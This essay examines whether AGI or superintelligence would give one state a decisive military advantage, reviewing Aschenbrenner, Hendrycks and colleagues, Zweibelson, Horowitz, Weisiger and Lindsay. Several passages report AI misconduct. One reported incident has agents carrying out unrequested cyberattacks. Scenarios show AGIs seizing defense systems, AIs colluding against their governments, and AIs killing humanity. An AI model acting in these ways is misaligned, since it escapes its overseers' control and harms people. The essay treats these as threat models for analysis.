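# Would artificial general intelligence give one side a decisive military advantage?

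## What a decisive gap would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Strategists, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, meaning one large enough to settle a conflict whatever the other side does. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites that recommendation as a sign that the case for racing to build AGI is gaining influence in US politics, but adds that this case had not yet done much to shape military or industrial policy.

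One picture of a decisive gap is Iraq in 2003, when a US-led force took Baghdad within about three weeks. Both sides had tanks, artillery and soldiers, but the US-led force had better versions of nearly all of them. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence (AI well beyond AGI) could bring as decisive an advantage as the US coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. A lead here is the calendar time by which one side reaches an AI capability before the other. He writes that the decisive gap in 1991 "wasn't godlike or unfathomable", and attributes it to guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors, tank sights, jets and reconnaissance.

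The other image, Dr. Manhattan, is a godlike character in *Watchmen*, the comic that Alan Moore wrote and Dave Gibbons drew in 1986–87. A laboratory accident in 1959 turns the physicist Jon Osterman into a being who can take rifles apart and blow up tanks without touching them, and the US government uses him as a weapon. According to a LitCharts study guide, in 1971 President Nixon asks him to fight in Vietnam, and the Vietcong surrender within two months of his arrival. He also serves as the ultimate deterrent to the Soviet Union. Someone who says that AGI will be no Dr. Manhattan means that no single asset will overpower armies and arsenals in this way.

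Moore gives Dr. Manhattan less power than the image suggests. *Watchmen* includes an essay by a fictional scientist, Milton Glass, who had hired Osterman before the accident. Glass concedes that Dr. Manhattan has brought a peace in which the West can do as it likes, but argues that it will not last, because even Dr. Manhattan could not stop every warhead in a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the summary in the fan-written Watchmen Wiki's *Dr. Manhattan* entry, Glass argues that such an attack would destroy parts of the United States, the United States would retaliate, and fallout would ruin most of the Northern Hemisphere. Glass also blames Dr. Manhattan's mere presence for speeding up the arms race.

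The plot shows a second weakness: a single asset can leave. After Dr. Manhattan abruptly leaves Earth, the Soviet Union invades Afghanistan, and Nixon's advisers discuss a nuclear first strike in his war room. According to The Comics Journal's *The Fallout of Dreams, the Demonstration of Shadows*, they tell Nixon that if the Soviets go on into Pakistan, it is 60 percent certain that they will also try to take Western Europe.

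Both comparisons describe a power that easily beats conventional forces, but neither shows it overcoming a nuclear arsenal. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in either war, and on Glass's account Dr. Manhattan could not neutralize the Soviet ones. It is also possible to reject the Dr. Manhattan comparison and still accept Aschenbrenner's, which requires only a broad technical edge in many kinds of equipment at once.

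### AGI and superintelligence

Most claims of decisive advantage are about superintelligence, a stronger form of AI than AGI that would be far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. These claims include Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison and the main military argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Wang.

Katzke and Futerman say they also chose superintelligence because it makes the clearest case for a decisive advantage. They write that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, and that building it first might matter less. Several narrow systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, might bring similar economic benefits. If advanced AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, they expect that other states could keep rough military parity by developing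 and adopting it themselves.

This way of thinking treats AI as a general-purpose technology, which matters, like electricity, through its many uses across an economy. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities in the Biden administration's Defense Department, takes the same view in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. Such technologies help a military directly by making new equipment possible, and indirectly by enriching the economy that pays for it. Horowitz thinks anyone looking for the AI equivalent of a nuclear weapon or a stealth bomber is missing the point. He also says nobody yet knows whether a state gains security in proportion to how advanced its AI is.

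Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage by a different route. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a way to speed up all future military innovation, so that its sole owner could go on to acquire weapons that nobody else has. If AGI can do the research that produces superintelligence, a lead in AGI might become a lead in superintelligence. A writer who says that AGI will be decisive may have this whole sequence in mind. That claim needs evidence that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence, and separate evidence that superintelligence would lead to usable weapons.

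Writers define AGI differently. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Marine Corps University's website, uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all useful domains. An AI that only equaled skilled professionals would not meet that definition, but many other writers would still call it AGI. Horowitz calls AGI a moving target because people tend to call a capability "programming" once a machine has it. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* acknowledges that there is no consensus on a definition and argues that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts. If that is right, the balance of power would not change on the date a state became the first to have AGI. Judging a state's advantage would require knowing how far ahead its systems are at a given time and what its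 forces can do with them.

### Three levels of advantage

An advantage can be decisive for one purpose and of little use for another, so it helps to separate three levels.

- Battlefield dominance is the ability to destroy a rival's conventional forces quickly and at small loss.
- Disarming capability is the ability to remove a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival can use it.
- Political control is the ability to make a defeated or threatened rival do what one wants, and keep doing it.

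Battlefield dominance falls far short of the ability to disarm a major nuclear state, because these states maintain second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. An attacker achieves little by destroying most of such a force. Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the United States could expect to win a total war against China, the prospect of losing one large American city is enough to hold it back. On that view, even a handful of surviving warheads can deter an attack.

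Political control is also a separate problem. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers the "wonder-weapons" that forecasters associate with AGI, including a cyberattack that fully disarms an opponent, sensing that exposes everything on the battlefield or the location of a nuclear arsenal, and an AGI that out-thinks human commanders or politicians. The paper accepts that any of these would change war dramatically, but argues that important constraints on turning military capability into political results would remain and might even tighten. A state can occupy a country and still fail to get a compliant government there. A threatened state can also give in before any fighting starts, so political control does not always require the other two.

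### How the common terms fit

The broadest term in the literature is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It covers all three levels for every rival at once. Bostrom had in mind any project that got far enough ahead, whether or not a state ran it.

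Katzke and Futerman define "decisive military advantage" more narrowly, with two conditions. Superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because with gradual gains other states could run their own projects and keep pace. It must also undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Their term therefore requires battlefield dominance and disarming capability, but it does not require political control. They assume both conditions hold because they aim to criticize the case for racing on its own premises, so their paper is not evidence that superintelligence would meet them.

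*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the "decisive military advantage" of those who favor racing as equivalent to Bostrom's concept, on the grounds that they are really asking how the United States could use AI to make its values dominate the world's future. Some of them may hope for this. But a state could disarm a rival and still be unable to make its values prevail there, so treating the two as equivalent assumes political control without showing how anyone would get it.

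The phrase "eternal 1991", from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is similarly ambiguous. Katzke and Futerman quote his call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", and they think it gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. In 1991 the United States could outmatch any conventional army it was likely to meet, but Moscow held thousands of nuclear warheads throughout the year. Taken literally, an eternal 1991 would give democracies battlefield dominance and a great deal of influence, but not the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. A rival planning for its own survival might not rely on that reading.

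Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to separating the first two levels. "Subnuclear dominance", in their terms, would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. This extends battlefield dominance to attacks on the economy behind the army, and the word "subdue" seems to imply some political control as well. Their other term, "strategic monopoly", covers an advantage that upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. A speaker in an interview that Lawfare published says more bluntly that the country with superintelligence gets to tell all the others what to do. Strategic monopoly thus combines disarming capability with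 political control, but it takes a separate argument to show that the first would lead to the second.

### A fleet and its submarines

An invented case shows how a country can reach one level of advantage and remain far from another. Suppose that country A, with weapons that AI helped to design, can find and sink any surface fleet within hours and lose almost nothing. It has battlefield dominance on the ocean, but its rival, B, keeps five missile submarines hidden at sea. If A has a 90 percent chance of destroying each submarine before it can fire, and the five chances are independent, the chance of destroying all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one submarine survives to launch. Even if the chance of destroying each submarine were 99 percent, the risk would still be about 5 percent. Because one missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads,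 a government that would not risk a single city could not treat B as disarmed.

The multiplication above works only if the chances of finding each submarine are independent. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean", in which submarines lose their stealth altogether, and that would expose all five together. Horowitz, too, lists better ocean sensing among the things that a huge supply of tireless AI scientists might produce, but he stresses that it is hard to predict which breakthroughs will come, and when. Even in a transparent ocean, A would still have to deal with any missiles that B keeps on land.

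A's ability to sink B's fleet could still be very valuable. If the two countries are fighting over an island, A can keep B from landing there, and B's remaining option is a nuclear exchange that would destroy B as well. B's leaders may well prefer to lose the island, and then battlefield dominance has decided the war. If A instead demands that B dissolve its government and accept occupation, B's leaders have much less to lose by launching, and A's ability to sink their ships does little to stop them. Finding every submarine and launcher would remove that danger, but A would still need B's officials, police and taxpayers to cooperate for years, and weapons built to sink ships are poorly suited to securing that.

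## The case that AGI would be decisive

Aschenbrenner gave the fullest statement of this case in June 2024, in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that contains the Gulf War comparison. He wants the United States to win, but his claim is about whichever country leads. He thinks that could be China, especially if it steals algorithms or finished models from American laboratories. He does not number his premises, but they run roughly like this:

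1. AGI automates AI research, and the automated researchers soon produce superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence, put to work on military research, gets through decades of weapons development in a few years.
3. A short lead therefore becomes a technology gap of decades (a technology gap is the difference between two sides' weapons, measured in years of ordinary progress).
4. Robot factories turn out the new weapons in enormous numbers.
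5. The result overwhelms any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.

AGI itself appears only in the first premise. The other four are about what superintelligence would do.

### From research to weapons

Aschenbrenner argues for the first premise in an earlier chapter, and in the military chapter he assumes that the result is billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the smartest human scientist. Ben Zweibelson makes a similar case in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) and gives a short argument for the premise. If an AI system could write a doctoral dissertation as good as a human's in one month, a thousand copies could write a thousand in that month, and some of the findings would help to improve the system. He thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence might take less than a year, because AGI agents could work on whatever was holding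 it back, including code, chips and electric power. This shows how copying could end a shortage of researchers, but not that researchers are the main thing in short supply.

Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with a thought experiment in which the military progress of the twentieth century takes less than ten years. Armies would have gone from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons. The example shows what such speed would mean for a country left behind, but it isn't evidence that AI could produce it. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much various frictions would slow things down, but he argues that a billion superintelligent scientists "will be able to do a lot".

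In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson similarly imagines Germany between the wars receiving technology a century ahead of its time, and invading Poland in 1938 with stealth bombers and fighters as good as the F-35. He then turns to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he says proposes that powerful AI could make discovery 10 or even 100 times faster. But the benefits he cites from the essay are mostly medical, such as curing most cancers and preventing Alzheimer's disease. Zweibelson himself extends the argument to bombers, which assumes that weapons programs would speed up about as much as medical research.

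If progress did go that fast, the third premise would follow. A century of progress in under a decade is an acceleration factor above ten, meaning that each calendar year with AI's help would bring more than ten years of ordinary technical progress. A lead of two or three years would therefore be worth at least the 20 to 30 years by which Aschenbrenner thinks the coalition was ahead of Iraq, which is why he claims that one to three years could be enough.

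Aschenbrenner also uses the Gulf War to argue that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive advantage. Showing that some exotic weapon is impossible would therefore not refute his argument. He does expect exotic weapons, and calls "completely new paradigms" more important than drone swarms or superhuman hacking, but his case for battlefield dominance does not depend on them.

The factories also depend on the prediction that robotics will advance until machines can do all physical labor. In the military chapter, Aschenbrenner assumes this without arguing for it. On that assumption, he finds it plausible that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that within at most a decade the leader's economy would dwarf those behind it. He imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if AI agents can do the work of skilled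 employees, a country can turn capital into labor, and its stock of advanced chips may come to matter more than the size of its population.

The side leading in AGI would probably get better weapons before it got many more of them. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the leader's grows by 30 percent a year while the rival's doesn't grow. The leader's economy would be about 2.2 times the size of the rival's after three years, and ten times the size after nearly nine. Weapons production could grow faster than the whole economy, but at these growth rates a lead of one to three years would give an advantage mainly through better weapons.

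### Against a nuclear power

Beyond battlefield dominance, Aschenbrenner thinks it "seems likely" that superintelligence would let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent preemptively, without suffering significant casualties. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones might also slip behind enemy lines to sabotage the nuclear forces. He adds that a new scientific paradigm might bring, for example, a way to deactivate all the warheads remotely.

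All of this is conjecture about future technology. The one real event he cites is Iran's 2024 missile attack on Israel, in which the defenders intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles. That rate is remarkable against conventional warheads, but it would let through three of 300 nuclear missiles. The Gulf War doesn't support this step either, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The remark that nothing godlike is necessary is therefore convincing only for battlefield dominance.

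Hendrycks and colleagues also take disarmament seriously, but they claim less. They list "superweapons" that AI might make possible. Those that could threaten nuclear deterrence include an anti-missile system that leaves an adversary unable to strike back, and a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions or capabilities. They also allow for "unknown unknowns". They do not say that any of these will work. Their argument may need only the possibility, because they think merely pursuing such a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before it succeeds.

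Zweibelson makes the strongest claim. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that the winner of the AGI race may immediately gain an advantage that no collection of nuclear or conventional weapons could deter, and that a rival could regain military parity only by reaching AGI too. His main argument is that an AGI, which by his definition far exceeds human understanding, would find ways around any defense humans could build. This is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show that there is a way to disable, say, a submarine that nobody can find. Zweibelson asserts his conclusion without working through such cases.

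### How short a lead would be enough

Aschenbrenner's claim about one to three years is separate from his claim about months, which applies only if there is a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems. A few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He suggests that the first superintelligences might be decisive even before they were widely deployed. They might shut down older militaries by hacking, direct small drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader and official and their families, or design new biological weapons.

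This is a different argument, and he hedges it with "plausible" and "perhaps". It does not require decades of weapons research or an economy full of robots, so pointing out that factories take years to build does not refute it. But a side relying on a lead of months would have little time to turn a working technology into equipped, trained and supplied forces. Its attack would probably have to work the first time, against systems that the other side had strong reasons to protect.

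*Strong Artificial Intelligence* is less clear about timing. Zweibelson says the advantage may be immediate, but he also says a US lead of three to six months might not be enough to offset Chinese gains. He thinks one to two years might be enough, and that anything longer makes no further difference. These claims fit together poorly. If the first country to reach AGI immediately gained an advantage that nothing could deter, it would have little reason to worry about a rival three months behind. The claims about lead times seem to treat the advantage as something a country must build up after reaching AGI, as Aschenbrenner's longer lead does.

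Amodei has given no figure of this kind for winning a war. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he described the goal of AI companies as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", as if 10 million polymaths, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner, had suddenly appeared. He expected this to speed up a nation's economy and science, and probably to help it analyze intelligence and control swarms of drones. He was confident that it would be "a source of a lot of power", but he did not explain how that power would lead to victory.

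He did mention a two-year lead, but in discussing safety. He said that a United States two years ahead of China could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, he told ChinaTalk, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use the technology to dominate them. Aschenbrenner also wants a lead large enough that the leader can "cash in" part of it for safety, and he too uses six months as an example. After a six-month delay, a country that had been two years ahead would still have an 18-month lead, which is within the range he thinks could be decisive, while a country that had been two months ahead would have fallen behind.

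### What the winner could make others do

These authors all think the advantage would extend beyond destroying armies to political control, but they have different kinds of control in mind. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries and make his rule at home permanent. Robotic police would obey him without question, and surveillance and lie detection would expose dissent, so neither a coup nor an uprising could succeed. Aschenbrenner is fairly specific about how such a regime would control its own people, but he says much less about how it would govern a country it had defeated.

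Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its advantage to strike a bargain with China. Once it is clear that the US will win, the US would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to agree because it would know it could not win. The US would not need to occupy China, and China would give up much less than it would by surrendering. But the plan depends on a guess about how frightened leaders would behave, and Aschenbrenner himself mentions the danger of last-ditch military attempts to sabotage the Western effort.

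Amodei's "robust military superiority" was part of a similar plan. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the passage from his 2024 essay in which a coalition of democracies uses this superiority as the stick and the benefits of powerful AI as the carrot. Countries would receive the benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing "a superior foe".

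This plan is more politically ambitious than Aschenbrenner's bargain, because it is meant to spread democracy as well as settle the rules for AI, but its military claim is smaller. Superiority over a rival's conventional forces might be enough if the benefits on offer were attractive, and Amodei does not claim in the passage that the coalition could disarm anyone. By January 2026 he was also stressing limits on the democracies themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand was that they use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

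Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state which alone had superintelligence might overpower others as completely as the Conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. That victory was more complete than the one in the Gulf War, since the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico, whereas the coalition of 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state with a strategic monopoly could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and that AI-driven surveillance might support an unshakable totalitarian regime. Their analogy illustrates how complete they think the dominance might be, but they do not use it to argue that the same thing would happen between modern states.

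Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* describes a way to gain political control without first defeating an army, which it calls "phantasmal war". In this scenario, an AGI attacks a society's shared sense of what is real. It floods social media with convincing fabrications while unattributable cyberattacks paralyze infrastructure and financial markets collapse. Soldiers never leave their barracks because the AGI has distorted the social reality that motivates them.

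In one fictional scenario, China moves against Taiwan in 2030 and, almost overnight, 80 percent of Taiwanese stop wanting to resist. The holdouts appear to be people who avoid certain social media or have little access to computers. An AI that could do this would bypass most of the steps between research and factory production. The scenario does not show that any system could change a whole population's loyalties so quickly.

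### To race or to hold back

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must win the race. He considers an early international treaty fanciful because either side could gain too much by breaking it. The others share much of his fear, but not all of them agree that the United States must win.

Amodei (2026) has changed his advice and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI has begun to help build its successors and that, in a summer incident involving the company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

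Amodei limits the slowdown, however, because of China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. Even if those projects kept their AI under control, he says, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". He also wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible, to give them "the breathing room we need" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

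Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but calls this argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. The criticism seems fair for the quoted passage, which gives drones as its only example and omits the intermediate steps that Aschenbrenner at least tries to supply. Amodei also does not specify the level of advantage. Several democracies have nuclear weapons, and a drone force that could beat their armies would not by itself eliminate those weapons.

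The breathing room might also be small. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published by Amodei's company, Anthropic, says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in the intelligence of their models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still holds that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that halting development is infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such limits would affect the first premise of Aschenbrenner's argument. Without full recursive self-improvement, a lead of a year or two in AI would probably be worth fewer years of progress in weapons. The limits would slow only the democracies unless China accepted similar ones. Amodei wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China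 while keeping its export controls.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept the danger but oppose a race to build superintelligence. A state that hurries toward it may lose control of it, which endangers every other state. If the state keeps control, it threatens its rivals' survival. Either way, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter an open bid for monopoly. They still want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and manufacture their own chips, but they oppose any attempt to gain so much power that other states cannot safely let it succeed.

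The race might also produce a winner that is not a state. Zweibelson points out in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that an AGI, unlike a nuclear bomb, could choose its own ends and turn against its operators. In his opening scenario, an American AGI takes over US defense systems in May 2030, and its Chinese counterpart responds within 12 hours. The two destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, leaving humanity in seventeenth-century conditions. Despite this danger, he urges the "Free World" to win the race, a conclusion Hendrycks and colleagues do not share.

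The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. A fictional American company automates its AI research during 2027, while China steals one of its models and stays close behind. In one ending, both countries build robot economies and arm themselves with AI-designed weapons. The AIs negotiate a peace that serves their own ends, and in 2030 they kill humanity with biological weapons. In the other ending, the United States slows down long enough to bring its AI under control. China's AI secretly betrays its government in a deal with the American AI, and later sabotages the Communist Party's attempt to put down protests.

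Separate forecasts support the scenario's speed of AI progress, but its military events are fictional and carry no more weight as evidence than Zweibelson's. In the first ending, the AIs have a decisive advantage at all three levels, and both governments have lost. In the second, the United States gets its way inside China without having to defeat the Chinese army, because China's AI changes sides.

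## The case that AGI would not be decisive

Few skeptics think AGI would be useless in war. Alex Weisiger, the political scientist who wrote the essay for Perry World House, expects the country that develops it to gain real military advantages, and Horowitz told ChinaTalk that he has long been extremely bullish on AI for national defense. They doubt that these advantages would settle a conflict. A skeptic can reach that view by denying any one of four separate claims: that AGI would open a wide technology gap, that the gap would open quickly, that it would last, or that the country ahead could use it to get what it wanted.

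### No single weapon and no single date

The most direct answer to the Dr. Manhattan picture is Horowitz's remark that AI is a general-purpose technology, "not a specific widget". He told ChinaTalk that people who expect AGI to transform war make two questionable assumptions. One is that AGI is binary, so that a country either has it or doesn't, and capabilities jump suddenly when it arrives. Horowitz allows that this might be true. But AI might also keep improving without anyone being able to say when it became AGI, and armed forces would then have a stream of better systems to adopt. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one.

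This argument only partly counters the claim that a gap would open quickly, because smooth progress can still be fast. If technological progress became ten times faster, a one-year lead would become a ten-year technology gap without any sudden jump. The argument is stronger against Zweibelson's claim that the winner might gain an unstoppable advantage immediately.

The other assumption is that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption. Horowitz says the history of military innovation suggests otherwise. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but that old bureaucracies, the budget system and friction between the president and Congress will slow the government's adoption of them, while China may make them later but adopt them faster. On this view, a lead in AI research need not produce a military lead, and the side with the weaker AI could even have the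 stronger military. The objection has less force against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a side with a lead of months relies mostly on hacking or a small number of drones.

Horowitz also concedes that, besides better ocean sensing, tireless AI scientists might produce batteries good enough for laser weapons and materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar. This is close to Aschenbrenner's second premise, though Horowitz does not claim that decades of progress would happen in a few years.

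### Where the gains would come from

In the same ChinaTalk interview, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, sorts military AI into three uses. Insight means finding things in intelligence data, such as Russian tanks in satellite images. Autonomy means a machine can move or strike with little or no human supervision. Decision support means helping commanders coordinate a force, for instance by combining phone records, radar images and radio signals into one picture of the battlefield. Joshi thinks the search for transformative applications should focus most on decision support, although it is hard to define.

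His best example is autonomy. Ukrainian operators told him that an elite drone pilot can hit the target up to 70 to 75 percent of the time, but an average one perhaps 15 to 20 percent, partly because jamming cuts the signal. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred meters, the hit rate is above 80 percent, and the operator needs about 30 minutes of training. An average pilot would therefore get at least four times as many hits from the same number of drones.

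That is a large gain from software far short of AGI, and rivals can copy it. Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for a period when cheap manufacturing and widely available guidance let nearly everyone strike accurately at low cost. Joshi adds that finding targets is only part of the job. He quotes a 2023 warning in the *British Army Review* that an enemy may field more units than an army has sensors or long-range weapons to deal with. He also doubts that autonomy will soon be good enough for crowded cities, where a weapon could mistake a school bus for a target.

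Joshi's examples suggest a narrower gap, in which AI improves things that armies already do and both sides still need large stocks of weapons, though he never says that a wide gap is impossible. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that Amodei would find this framework too timid, because Amodei has "an entirely new paradigm" in mind. The objection is fair, because we can't learn much about weapons that nobody has thought of yet from a list of uses drawn from the war in Ukraine.

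### Outthinking an enemy who expects it

In his Perry World House essay, Weisiger writes that an AGI could make better and faster decisions than humans, but he thinks competition limits the value of both quality and speed.

Weisiger's argument about better decisions comes from game theory. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable by using mixed strategies, which means choosing at random among several courses of action. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and tosses a coin to decide which. An attacker that must commit before seeing the result will pick the unguarded pass half the time, however intelligent it is. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. His historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had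 understood sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed.

Flipping a coin to choose which pass to defend protects the defender only from an enemy who guesses well. It doesn't help against an enemy with sensors good enough to see which pass the defender chose, or weapons strong enough to break through either one. Weisiger's argument is therefore strong against the claim that AGI would be decisive by commanding forces better, but much weaker against the claim that it would be decisive by developing better sensors and weapons, which is the role that matters most in Aschenbrenner's account.

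Weisiger makes a similar point about ground combat. Defenders disperse, hide, and give up territory to gain time, so even the best route through a well-prepared defense would involve substantial losses for the attacker. He adds that an AGI might have blind spots, especially when first deployed, because current AI combines impressive problem solving with unexpected failures of basic reasoning, and enemies would look for those failures.

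Weisiger thinks cyberwar is where AGI could most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin. But Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, and it has not disabled Ukrainian society. He also argues that an AGI would have no reliable way past an air gap, which keeps critical computers disconnected from outside networks. This seems a little too confident, since investigators generally think that Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached isolated machines on removable drives. Horowitz cites Stuxnet as evidence of how hard such attacks are, so an air gap may be a serious obstacle that a capable attacker can sometimes overcome.

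Countermeasures and losses also limit what speed can achieve. Each innovation in the war in Ukraine has prompted a response, such as jamming or simple netting to catch drones. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target. Advanced militaries have so much firepower that few systems would survive for long in a war between them. The side with AGI would have to keep replacing its systems, so its rate of production would limit what it could do. He expects the gap between advanced and backward militaries to grow, but he thinks the gain over an advanced military without AGI would be smaller, partly because less capable AI would provide much of the benefit of speed. He also expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions harder to take.

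These are arguments for expecting a smaller gap. Weisiger and Aschenbrenner disagree most plainly about production, because Aschenbrenner assumes that robot factories, which Weisiger doesn't discuss, would remove the constraint.

### Lindsay's objections

Lindsay (2025), who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, rejects more of the case for a decisive advantage than any other skeptic. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, he compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. He disputes the belief that AI will soon be smarter than the smartest people and will therefore decide wars.

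Lindsay first doubts that such AI will exist, putting the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence, and he accepts that AI will beat humans at many specific tasks. His reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks today's language models still cannot make real moral and institutional commitments to the social world. If he is right, the widest gaps in AI capability between rivals will never occur. But a system may not need to care about anything to design a missile or find a flaw in software, so the argument seems to cover only some of the abilities that matter in war.

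Lindsay also says that forecasts of rapid AI progress look precise but rest on contested data and dubious assumptions, and that AI companies, defense contractors and procurement offices all benefit from exaggeration. This is a good reason to discount confident predictions from people in the industry, though it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong.

Lindsay's complaint about logic is less convincing. He finds contradictions in the last book by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, written with Schmidt and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. The book describes AI as both a key determinant of world order and a destabilizing force, and predicts that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence while machines kill with great precision. Lindsay points out that anything follows from a contradiction, so a story built on one can justify any policy. But these claims are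 compatible, because a machine can identify a target reliably while a president is unsure of a rival's intentions, and a race for AI could produce disorder before one country imposed order. Aschenbrenner's premises may have other faults, but they don't contradict one another.

The military part of the critique starts from the "OODA loop", a standard description of decisions in war as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data. Lindsay argues that judgment about goals, values and meaning guides the whole cycle, and that this judgment is as much a human function now as it was in the Bronze Age. He thinks automated warfare will therefore depend on people even more. This is a good argument against the idea of an AI winning a war by itself, but a weaker one against the idea of a country winning decisively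 by using AI. People in that country can keep choosing the goals while machines do nearly everything else faster than the enemy. The Gulf War, for example, was lopsided even though human judgment guided both armies.

Finally, Lindsay says that war is a bargaining process in which both sides suffer harm. People are resolved to kill and die, while AI has nothing at stake. Making killing easier changes how much the other side would suffer by holding out, but that side still decides whether to do so. AI also relies on data centers that need land, labor and capital, and on institutions that war disrupts. Here he denies that the gap would be useful, and this objection would stand even if he were wrong about everything else. He fears that governments that expect a lot from AI will stumble into long wars that it fails to win for them.

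### What a victory would buy

Weisiger also questions how useful military superiority would be, even if it came from the wonder-weapons he considers speculative. He writes in the Perry World House essay that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. AGI might make such a task harder, because people who suspect that every conciliatory message is machine-made propaganda may resist more stubbornly. He also doubts that a reliable nuclear monopoly would win everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons.

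This argument is about political control and does not dispute battlefield dominance. How much it matters depends on what the winner demands. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States tried to install new governments, which is among the most ambitious aims a war can have. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain would leave China's government in place, so those wars are weaker evidence of whether frightened leaders would agree to it.

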